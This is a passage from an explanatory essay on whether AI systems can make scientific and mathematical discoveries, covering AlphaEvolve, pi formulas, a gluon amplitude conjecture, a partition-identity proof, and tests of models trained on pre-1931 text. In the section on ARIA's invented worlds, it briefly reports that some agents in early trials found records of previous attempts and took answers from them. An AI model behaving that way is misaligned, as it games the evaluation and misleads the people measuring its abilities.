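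Google DeepMind followed FunSearch in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which works on the same principle but can write programs in any language and rewrite much larger pieces of code. Its most famous result is about multiplying square matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7, and applying it twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

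The team tried AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. According to Chen and Jiang, it matched the best known result for 38 and beat it for 14, so it fell short on two. Soon afterwards Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic reworked the 48-multiplication scheme so that it no longer needs complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to large n×n matrices, the scheme takes about n^2.79 operations, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. Methods with exponents near 2.37 already existed, though they are useful only in theory. The result therefore gave a new answer for 4×4 matrices but helped little with the general problem.

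The team also ran AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. One success was a better upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal halves so that the most common difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs as few times as possible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the system works best on problems where the goal is to find an object with a good numerical property, such as an inequality with a better constant. The user suggests the problem, and AlphaEvolve can then improve both the object and the search strategy. It often develops different strategies for the early and late stages of a search.

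Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, used a similar system to look for binary codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. The system found seven record codes, and standard modifications of them improved 22 entries in the published tables. One of the new codes encodes 21 bits as 172 so that any two codewords differ in at least 66 places.

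### Sorting out the formulas for π

There are so many formulas for π that it is hard to know which are really different. In 1999, L. J. Lange published a continued fraction for π that Lord Brouncker had derived in 1656. *From Euler to AI* (Raz, Shalyt and colleagues, 2025), a later project from the Ramanujan Machine's group, set out to collect the published formulas and find the connections between them.

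They started with the source files of 455,050 papers, which contained 121,662 equations with the symbol π. Most of these had nothing to do with calculating π. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them down to 3,367 candidates. The larger GPT-4o sorted these by type and translated the usable ones into code, trying again when the code failed. GPT-4o sometimes got the value of a formula wrong, so the group computed each value and used a standard algorithm to confirm its relation to π. This left 385 formulas.

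The language models were not used after this point. Conventional software rewrote each formula as a recurrence, a rule that computes each term from the ones before it, which reduced the 385 formulas to 153 distinct recurrences. A new algorithm then searched for exact transformations between these. It proved connections for 360 of the 385 formulas, and 166 came from a single object, a conservative matrix field.

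This object is like a three-dimensional grid with a small matrix attached to each step. Multiplying the matrices along a path gives a result that depends only on where the path starts and ends. Walking forever in one direction gives one formula for π, and another direction may give a different one. The group had found the structure a few years earlier while generating formulas by computer, before it began using language models. The structure is the project's strongest candidate for a new concept, because it is short and lets people restate and connect formulas that look unrelated.

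Raz and colleagues proved that a series for 4/π in Ramanujan's 1914 paper is equivalent to one that Zhi-Wei Sun published more than a century later. Ramanujan's series includes the factors 1123, 22583, 44043, …, which increase by 21460 each time, and Sun's has a quadratic expression in their place. Raz and colleagues also found that one of the Ramanujan Machine's early formulas for π, with aₙ = 2n + 3 and bₙ = n(n + 2), is a transformed version of one that Gauss published in 1813.

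The matrix field can also generate formulas on demand. Raz and colleagues used it to produce a sample of 1,693 different formulas for π. Novelty is therefore very weak evidence that a formula for π is important.

Language models of the time were poor at finding such connections. Given ten pairs of equivalent formulas, GPT-4o proved two of the equivalences and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview proved five. A year later, in July 2026, *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (Ramanujan Machine Group, 2026) set ten problems about constants, including a continued fraction for 6/(3 − π) and a recurrence that produces π + e. The group had unpublished proofs for eight of them and posed the other two as open problems. In 2019 the group's program had made conjectures for people to prove, but now the group wanted formulas that would be hard for AI. It explains that the formulas are complicated mostly because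 AI "can immediately prove most simple forms".

### Has an LLM-based system found a formula of Ramanujan's type?

LLM-based systems have guessed at least one new closed formula and proved identities of a kind Ramanujan worked on. There does not yet seem to be a published case of such a system producing a new series for 1/π, or a surprising new identity between infinite series, without people first supplying the examples or the conjecture.

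The guessed formula comes from particle physics. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and a scattering amplitude is a number from which physicists calculate how likely a particular collision is. Each gluon has a helicity, a kind of spin direction, which is either plus or minus. The standard textbook argument is that if exactly one gluon has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation, called tree level. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out that this argument relies on a choice that is not available when the momenta line up in a special way, called the half-collinear regime. This regime requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no experiment could reproduce it, but such cases often help physicists understand a theory.

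The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for three, four, five and six gluons. The expression for six already has 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the model GPT-5.2 Pro then found much simpler forms for the case where one gluon comes in and all the others go out. Each is a product of brackets, and each bracket is a sum of two signs, where a sign is either +1 or −1. There is one bracket for three gluons, and there are two for four, three for five and four for six. The model guessed that the pattern continues for any number n of gluons:

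A = (1/2^(n−2)) × (product over m = 2, …, n − 1 of [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2+…+m)])

Here s(x, y) is the sign of a certain product of the momenta x and y, and 2+…+m means the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Half the sum of two signs is 1, 0 or −1, so the amplitude is always one of these three numbers.

A second OpenAI model worked for about twelve hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from a standard recursion, which adds up contributions from all the ways of cutting the list of gluons into consecutive blocks. In this region, any block with more than one gluon contributes zero, so only the cut into single gluons remains. Rewriting its contribution in terms of signs gives the formula. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicists then spent a week checking the work by hand.

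People chose the problem, found the regime where the amplitude is not zero, and calculated the first cases. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a review from one of OpenAI's competitors, accepts that the conjecture came from the model but calls it pattern recognition, "a different thing than the conceptual leap of knowing where to look". The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had wondered about these amplitudes for about fifteen years, said he had long felt that computers might automate the search for simple formulas. Both descriptions fit what happened. They would also fit Ramanujan's discovery of the number 1103, but he had built the rest of that formula himself and had chosen 58 as the place to look.

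Some later papers follow up on the formula. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) covers gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity, and reduces a five-particle expression with 44 terms to a product of three short factors in one region. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) discusses these amplitudes as the exception to the usual result that they are zero.

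### The Kanade–Russell identities

The case closest to Ramanujan's own mathematics concerns partitions. In 1894 L. J. Rogers proved two identities that Ramanujan later found independently. One is that any whole number has as many partitions into parts that differ by at least 2 as into parts that leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5. In 2014 Shashank Kanade and Matthew Russell used a computer search, without a language model, to find more statements of this kind.

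One of their conjectures is that every whole number has equally many partitions of two kinds. In the first kind, parts two places apart differ by at least 3, and neighbouring parts that differ by 0 or 1 add up to a multiple of 3. In the second kind, every part leaves remainder 1, 3, 6 or 8 when divided by 9. The number 6 has four of each. The first kind are 6, 5+1, 4+2 and 3+3, and the second kind are 6, 3+3, 3+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1+1.

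This conjecture and two close relatives stayed open for more than ten years. *The three Kanade–Russell identities modulo nine* (Mizuno, 2026) proves all three and describes in unusual detail how two OpenAI models found the proof. Yuma Mizuno, a mathematician in Cork, had been giving the problem to each new model, at first along with his own failed attempts. On 22 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol discovered that one of the infinite series in the problem could be written as a determinant of simpler ones, but it could not finish the proof. In September, Mizuno gave the problem to GPT-6 Astra, which completed the proof.

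The proof turns the counts into coefficients of infinite series in a variable q. Let A, B and C be the series for the first kind of partition in the three conjectures, and let A′, B′ and C′ be the series for the second kind. GPT-6 Astra found that the cubic polynomial

X³ + qY³ − q²Z³ + 3qXYZ

has the same value for A, B, C as for A′, B′, C′. Shunsuke Tsuchioka had already proved that no coefficient in A, B or C is smaller than the matching one in A′, B′ or C′. If some coefficient were larger, the earliest surplus would show up as a surplus in the value of the polynomial. The two values are equal, so there is no surplus and the series are identical. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the proof in Lean.

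The models had plenty of earlier work to draw on, including Tsuchioka's inequalities and a set of formulas conjectured by Wang and Wang that gave a clue to the cubic. The common value of the polynomial contains the sum of q^(r² + rs + s²) over all whole numbers r and s, a function from one of the "corresponding theories" that Ramanujan announced in 1914. But nobody had combined the cubic with the inequalities before, and Mizuno saw only afterwards that the cubic follows naturally from a symmetry of the series on the second side. The result is certainly a new answer, and the cubic may also count as a new method if it works on other identities. The same calculations have already helped to prove Wang and Wang's formulas.

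Experts were also close to the result using other methods. The day after Mizuno finished the manuscript, Ernest Xia's preprint appeared with a different proof that covered these three identities and two more.

The models have played smaller roles in other work in this area. *Proofs of Some Kanade–Russell Mod 12 Conjectures* (2026) used AI for some calculations and arguments, which its author then verified. *Automatic partition identities* (2026) used ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help program an automatic search for proofs, but a person developed the theory without AI. People also still find new Ramanujan-type series themselves. *Analytical Evaluation of Signature 2 Ramanujan-Type Series via Elementary Transformations* (2026) contains six series that Ken Ono identified as new, and it used AI only for translation and polishing the English.

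### What people decide before the search starts

In all the search programs, people decide in advance what type of candidate to search for and how to score it. The Ramanujan Machine searching among continued fractions would never produce an integral, however long it ran. FunSearch wrote priority functions because its designers had left that part of the program for it to fill in, and it favored larger cap sets because they had chosen size as the score.

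These choices remain when agents do the work. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), which looks for formulas for the amplitudes of water waves, the agents can derive a formula however they like. But their instructions require them to compare every candidate with the output of a given program for at least four values of n, and match it to one part in ten billion. When the search for codes by Seddas and colleagues stalled, experts pointed it towards new strategies.

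Mizuno's models had more freedom because a proof can use any objects that help, and nobody had asked for a cubic polynomial. But the statement to prove was fixed, and Kanade and Russell had supplied it twelve years earlier.

It is easy to choose a score for some of Ramanujan's work. A program that ranked series for 1/π by how many correct digits each term adds would have put his series containing the number 1103 near the top. It is much harder to think of a score that would have led a program to the mock theta functions before 1920, because their value lay in a definition nobody had yet written down.

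## Newton and Einstein, and attempts to have models repeat their discoveries

Isaac Newton and Albert Einstein changed the terms physicists use to state their problems, as the mock theta functions later did for one small branch of mathematics. Both men borrowed heavily, and the historical record is good enough to separate what they borrowed from what they added. The record also dates their discoveries closely, so researchers can train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it reaches the same result. In the published trials, no language model has yet reached the new theory from the old evidence. But most of the models were small, and several of the trials tested something other than whether a model could repeat the discovery.

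### Newton's series for the circle

In the winter of 1664–65 Newton, then a student at Cambridge, read John Wallis's *Arithmetica Infinitorum*, in which Wallis tried to find the area of a circle. The curve y = (1 − x²)^(1/2), with x running from 0 to 1, is a quarter of a circle of radius 1, and nobody knew how to find the area under it directly. Wallis replaced the exponent 1/2 with whole numbers, worked out those areas, which is easy, and tried to guess the areas for the exponents in between.

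Newton made one change. Wallis had always taken the whole area, from 0 to 1, which gives a single number for each curve. Newton stopped at an arbitrary point x, so that each area became a row of powers of x with a visible pattern:

| Curve | Area from 0 to x |
|---|---|
| (1 − x²)⁰ | x |
| (1 − x²)¹ | x − (1/3)x³ |
| (1 − x²)² | x − (2/3)x³ + (1/5)x⁵ |
| (1 − x²)³ | x − (3/3)x³ + (3/5)x⁵ − (1/7)x⁷ |

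The denominators are the odd numbers, and the numerators are the rows of Pascal's triangle: 1; 1, 1; 1, 2, 1; 1, 3, 3, 1. The circle has exponent 1/2, so its row should lie halfway between the top two. The numerator of x³ goes 0, 1, 2, 3 down the table, so for the circle it should be 1/2.

For the rest of the row, Newton noticed that if the numerator of x³ is m, the later ones follow by multiplying in turn by (m − 1)/2, (m − 2)/3, (m − 3)/4 and so on. With m = 3 this gives 3, 3, 1, 0, and the row stops. He put m = 1/2 into the same rule and got 1/2, −1/8, 1/16, −5/128, …, which goes on forever. With the alternating signs of the table, the area under the circle is

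x − x³/6 − x⁵/40 − x⁷/112 − 5x⁹/1152 − …

At x = 1/2, the same area is π/12 + √3/8 by ordinary geometry. Six terms of the series then give π ≈ 3.141595, whose first five decimals are correct.

Newton then saw that he didn't need the areas. The same numerators, without the odd denominators, give the curve itself:

(1 − x²)^(1/2) = 1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − x⁶/16 − 5x⁸/128 − …

Newton checked his series for √(1 − x²) by multiplying it by itself. The x⁴ terms cancel, then the x⁶ terms, and so on, leaving 1 − x². He never gave a general proof of the rule behind it, now called the binomial series. He found the rule much as Ramanujan found many of his results, by extending a pattern and testing the outcome.

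Newton took the idea of interpolating from Wallis, and Pascal's triangle was already centuries old. He added the rule for fractional exponents and the habit of multiplying, dividing and integrating infinite series like ordinary polynomials. This was a new method, and most of his calculus rests on it.

Newton used his binomial rule to derive the sine series in the 1660s, but mathematicians in Kerala, in south-west India, had found infinite series for the sine, cosine and arctangent by about 1400, among them π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …. These series are traditionally credited to Madhava of Sangamagrama, and the *Yuktibhāṣā*, a book of about 1530, contains proofs. There is no good evidence that anyone in Europe knew of the Indian work. In Boden's terms, the sine series was new to Newton but not to the world, while the general binomial rule seems to have been new in both senses.

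### From Kepler's laws to gravitation

Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion. The first two, published in 1609, are that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third, published in 1619, is that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of the size of its orbit, with the same constant of proportionality for every planet.

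For a circular orbit, a law of force follows from there in a few lines. A body moving at speed v around a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. It covers 2πr in time T, so v = 2πr/T and the acceleration is 4π²r/T². By Kepler's 1619 law, T² = kr³ for some constant k. The acceleration is therefore 4π²/(kr²), which is inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

By the early 1680s, Robert Hooke, Edmond Halley and Christopher Wren, all in London, had the idea of an inverse-square attraction, and Hooke had suggested it to Newton in a letter. But none of them could connect such a force with an elliptical orbit. Halley put the question to Newton in 1684, and Newton's answer grew into the *Principia* of 1687.

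The larger step was to claim that the force is the same one that makes things fall on Earth. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so an inverse-square pull should be 3,600 times weaker there. Falling bodies near the ground accelerate at 9.81 m/s², so the Moon should accelerate at 9.81/3600, or 0.00272 m/s². Calculating its acceleration from its distance (384,400 km) and period (27.3 days), using 4π²r/T², also gives 0.00272 m/s².

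Newton went on to claim that every piece of matter attracts every other, in proportion to both masses. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) contrasts Kepler's laws, which describe only planets, with Newton's, whose formulas also cover a cannonball's path and the Moon's pull on the tides. Kepler had already found the ellipses, and others were already discussing the inverse square, but universal gravitation was a new concept. It let people restate seemingly unrelated problems about tides, comets and the shape of the Earth.

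### Einstein's two theories of relativity

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, and found no sign of that motion. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

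Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity starts from two postulates. One is that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a constant speed in a straight line. The other is that light crosses empty space at one speed, c, however fast its source is moving. The two seem to contradict each other, because someone chasing a light beam ought to see it go more slowly. Einstein resolved this by giving up the assumption that everyone measures the same time.

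A clock made of two mirrors shows what this involves. Light bounces between mirrors a distance d apart, and for someone beside the clock each crossing takes d/c. If the clock moves past at speed v, a bystander sees the light take a slanted path. During a crossing of duration t the clock moves vt sideways and the light travels ct, so by Pythagoras (ct)² = d² + (vt)². This gives

t = (d/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

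which is longer than d/c. The moving clock runs slow. Newton's binomial rule with exponent −1/2 turns the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) into 1 + v²/2c² + …. Multiplied by mc², the v² term becomes ½mv², the familiar energy of motion, and the first term is the energy mc² that a body has when it is standing still.

Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of these formulas. Einstein mainly added a new account of what they describe. Lorentz thought the ether shortened moving objects, while Einstein derived the shortening from what "at the same time" means for observers in relative motion. A reader who judged the 1905 paper by its equations alone would have found little new in it and missed the new concept.

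General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, took much longer. It began in 1907, when Einstein was still at the patent office in Bern and realised that a person in free fall feels no weight. The equivalence principle generalises this: inside a small closed box, no experiment can distinguish gravity from acceleration of the box. The principle rests on a fact known since Galileo, that all bodies fall at the same rate, but Einstein drew new consequences from it. Light crossing an accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to the lift, so gravity must bend light too.

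Einstein did not know the mathematics he needed to turn the principle into a theory. In 1912 he asked his old classmate Marcel Grossmann for help, and Grossmann pointed him to Bernhard Riemann's 1854 geometry of curved spaces and to the calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had built for it. Einstein and Grossmann published a theory in 1913, but its equations were wrong, and Einstein did not find the right ones until November 1915.

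The planet Mercury helped him to tell them apart. The point of its orbit closest to the sun creeps forward, mostly because other planets pull on it. But even after allowing for them, astronomers had about 43 arcseconds per century left over, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. Urbain Le Verrier, who found the discrepancy in 1859, thought an unseen planet was responsible. The 1913 equations gave about 18 arcseconds. Those of 1915 say that the closest point advances on each orbit by an angle of

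6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the sun's mass, G is Newton's constant, and a and e are the size and eccentricity of the orbit. GM/c² is 1.48 km for the sun, and a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million km for Mercury, so the angle is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43.

Einstein took all the geometry from existing mathematics, and the size of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit had been published decades earlier. His new idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time, not a force. Very little data suggested this, which is why Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity as the test case for what language models lack.

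### Hassabis's proposal and the Einstein Test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it comes up with general relativity. He regards this as a test of general intelligence. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Philip Ball's *Nature* feature on such experiments, describes the proposal.

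How much a model would have to discover depends heavily on the cutoff date of its training texts. Texts through the end of 1911 already contain special relativity, the equivalence principle, Riemann's geometry, the calculus that goes with it, and Mercury's 43 arcseconds. They also include a paper by Einstein predicting that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. The model would have to connect the geometry to the physics and then find the equations, which took Einstein another four years. With a 1904 cutoff, it would also have to do his earlier work.

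If a model passing the test counted as recombination because all the ideas it needed had already been published, Einstein's own step would count too, and the word would no longer describe a limit on machines.

A model can easily pass falsely if later text slips into its training data or the prompt gives away the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself that falling people and Mercury's orbit belonged to one problem, so a prompt that presents them together gives away part of the discovery, and one that asks whether space might be curved gives away most of it. A failure is also ambiguous, because a weak model would fail whether or not language models can make such leaps. The obvious control is to give the same model routine physics problems from the period. If it can't solve those, its failure to find general relativity isn't evidence about originality.

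In May 2026, five researchers set out a stricter procedure, the Einstein Test. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough only after the developers have submitted their system's design and training plan. The committee then collects everything known before the breakthrough. The testers tell the system which problem scientists faced at the time, such as the puzzling behaviour of light, but must avoid pointing to facts that are clearly crucial only in hindsight.

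The system can also request experiments. If an experiment was possible with the equipment of the period, the testers supply the data. If not, the system may design its own apparatus, and the testers must have the experiment carried out. The run ends when the system announces a solution or gives up, and the system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The experiments make this a fairer test than a prompt alone, because Newton and Einstein could learn of the experimental results they needed.

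The proposal leaves hard practical decisions to others, including how many breakthroughs a system must repeat and who decides whether two theories are equivalent. No one seems to have published a run of the whole procedure yet. The proposal also includes a forward-looking version, in which a system that has passed gets all of today's knowledge and has to produce something new.

### Models trained only on old text

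*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current chatbot to pretend the year is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when the link between that knowledge and the question is indirect. The paper therefore turns to models that were not trained on later text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to doing what Hassabis proposed. He trained his model, Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He described observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as light knocking electrons out of metal (the photoelectric effect), and also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. He then looked for signs of quantum theory or relativity in its replies.

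According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta of 1905. Einstein also gave a formula that experimenters could test, in which the energy of each quantum is proportional to the frequency of the light. The model's remark led to no such prediction, and it stands out partly because readers today know what to look for. Most of the model's other replies sounded like nineteenth-century physics without getting the relations between the phenomena right.

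The lift was Einstein's own idea from 1907, so Hla's prompts already contained a good deal of the answer, yet the model still failed. Its failure would be more informative if the model were stronger. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as much text as Hla's model, and they did not make discoveries comparable to Einstein's either.

A larger attempt is talkie, the largest model of its kind that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford know of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. General relativity was fifteen years old by then, so talkie cannot repeat Einstein's discovery, but it could attempt later ones. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing's paper would be an excellent test for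 mathematics because it introduced the Turing machine, a short definition on which a whole field now depends.

So far they have tried something much easier. They showed talkie a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it solved some, but the correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. This is real but tiny generalisation by a model trained on no text about computers, and it falls far short of Turing's work.

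To measure how much training on old text hurt talkie's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The second model did better on standard tests, though the two were similar on basic language and arithmetic. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that much of the rest comes from the different mix of subjects and from badly scanned pages in the old text.

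Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult even with a strict cutoff. When asked about 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Dates in library catalogues can be wrong, and an old book may have a modern introduction. Modern AI systems for reading scans also sometimes insert present-day facts into old pages. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that the makers of talkie therefore used older character-recognition software, which makes more mistakes but does not insert later facts.

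*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces another such model, TypewriterLM, and a way to look for leaks using 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. For each event, a program gives the model a description that includes the year and measures how improbable the words are under the model. For TypewriterLM and similar models, the improbability starts to rise around the cutoff and stays higher afterwards, as expected if most later text is missing. But this is an average over many events, so a single leaked page on Einstein could spoil a relativity test without noticeably changing the average. The paper also points out that a model may have learned about even an old event from a modern account.

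TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff would suit Hassabis's experiment well, since it is late enough to include special relativity but too early for the final theory of gravity. The problem is that earlier cutoffs leave less text for training. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT of 2022, and in April 2026 they were training an intermediate one. A model trained only on English books would also lack the papers Einstein needed most. Talkie's training text is almost all English, but Einstein and Riemann wrote in German, and Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita used French for the published account of their calculus that Grossmann passed on.

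### Kepler's problem in disguise

Researchers can disguise a discovery from a strong modern model by changing the terminology, instead of removing the discovery from the training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary and ask models to solve them. This makes plain recall harder, though a model may still recognise the structure of a problem it has read about under another name. Whoever writes the puzzle also knows the answer, and so knows which facts to include.

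In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tested whether ChatGPT Pro could repeat Kepler's discovery of elliptical orbits from disguised data. He thought this was a fair test because Kepler's work with Tycho Brahe's observations was nearly pure data analysis, with little help from existing theory. He simulated two planets similar to Earth and Mars, with slightly different orbits, and recorded where the sun, the second planet and a pole star would appear from the first planet over 30 years. This produced about 15,000 observations, roughly ten times as precise as Brahe's. He removed all labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment, and that the rule behind them was very simple and almost geometrical.

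Kepler's difficulty was that Brahe had observed Mars from a moving planet. Each observation depended on the orbits of both Mars and the Earth, and neither orbit was known exactly. Kepler separated the two by comparing observations made 687 days apart, when Mars was back at the same place in its orbit but the Earth was not, so the two lines of sight crossed at Mars.

ChatGPT Pro worked for 67 minutes. It found the yearly cycle and a recurring pattern that Panchekha considers close to Kepler's key idea, but then it fitted more and more circular motions to the data, as astronomers did before Copernicus. Later it tried adding two circles together, which amounts to both planets going round the sun, but it got no further. Its final report described a "rotating ray / breathing-orbit system" and covered little about the simulated Mars. When Panchekha told it the answer was two ellipses seen on a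 sphere, it worked for another 41 minutes and concluded that the data supported this better than its own account, although it still couldn't reconstruct the observations.

Panchekha concluded that the model's insight was Copernican but not Keplerian. He admits that he may have made the task too hard by hiding the fact that the measurements were angles on a sphere, and this seems to be a serious problem. The disguise blocked recall, but it also removed information Kepler had, since he knew he was looking at the sky. The model mistook one of the two angles for a distance and never recovered. The test was also a single run with a single prompt, so it can't show how often the same model would have succeeded.

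### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A better-known experiment concerns the step from Kepler to Newton. Critics of chatbots often cite it, although the main model it tested was not a chatbot. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million weights and was trained on 20 billion tokens, all of them coordinates rather than text.

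Its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network used anything like Newton's law to make them. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already kept track of masses and distances should need few examples. Then they ran its answers through symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers.

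The formulas were nonsense, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one sample the force came out proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for different cases instead of one law. It had got about as far as Kepler, or perhaps not quite as far, because Kepler could state the shape of an orbit.

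The test may explain part of this. A light planet's path hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network's data contained little information about that mass, while the comparison model was given it. It would have been fairer to ask for accelerations, which do not depend on the planet's mass. But the lack of information about mass would not explain why the formulas were so strange or why they kept changing.

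The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* raises the question of size, since the largest language models have about ten thousand times as many weights. Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs from mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by putting the orbital data into the prompt. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, these also predicted the paths well but produced force laws unlike Newton's. Newton's law appeared many times in the training data of all three, so they had the concept but failed to recognise from bare numbers that it applied. That is a different weakness from being unable to invent the law.

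*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the small network and found that three changes were enough to fix it. The original network received positions as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins. At the start of training, it had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without a usable measure of distance, the network could not learn a law that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training data to keep small errors from building up from step to step.

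With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses. The remaining change was to let it see only the last few positions, and it is easy to see why this matters. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A network given a long record of the orbit can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to the points and continuing along it. With only two positions, it can't fit the ellipse, and to calculate the next position it also needs the acceleration, which comes from the force. Liu and colleagues found that a network given the short record developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

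This shows that transformers can learn such a law from orbits, but it is much weaker evidence that they could discover one. Liu and colleagues call their changes simple and general, and none includes the inverse-square law. But they shortened the record because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two, which nobody knew before Newton. As with the programs that search for formulas, people had supplied part of the answer in advance.

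Programs other than language models had recovered physical laws in a similar way long before. BBC Science Focus mentions a Cornell University program that found Newton's second law in data from a pendulum in 2009, and an MIT program that worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from a bouncing ball in 2018. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 project that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

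### Invented worlds

If the laws a model must discover are new, it cannot have read about them. ARIA, a British research funding agency, used this principle to build five small simulated worlds, which it describes in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). They represent chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a network of causes and effects. Each follows about five rules that do not hold on Earth, and ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

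The system under test, Albert, runs the same language model in several roles. After some initial exploration, a "theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, a "director" picks one, and a "technician" carries it out with the three to six instruments available in that world. The cycle repeats until the director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed. Unlike Hla's and Panchekha's models, this one can therefore run further experiments.

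Scores rose steeply over the six months before June 2026. The best models at that point were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, both older than GPT-6 Astra, which finished Mizuno's proof. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model ARIA tried could find.

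ARIA's scoring was generous. It kept each model's best result from three runs per world and did not penalize false rules, so a model could have submitted a long list of guesses without lowering its score. Telling true laws from false ones is a large part of a physicist's work. ARIA also had to isolate each run, because in early trials some agents had found records of previous attempts and looked for the answers there.

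Even so, these are the best results among the trials. They count against the claim that a language model can only find rules that appear in its training data, since ARIA made these rules up. But Albert's task was closer to Kepler's than to Einstein's. It started with the information that there were rules to find, and the instruments had already determined which quantities it could measure. In 1905 physicists had good clocks and measuring rods, and Einstein's contribution was to ask what their readings meant.

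## The argument that language models can only recombine

Several critics argue that no language model will ever produce a question like Einstein's about what clocks and measuring rods measure. Between March 2025 and August 2026, their case grew from a complaint about how companies train models into a claim that some mathematics is beyond these models, however much computing power they get. The complaint was partly right, but the claim of impossibility is much harder to defend.

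### Manifold filling

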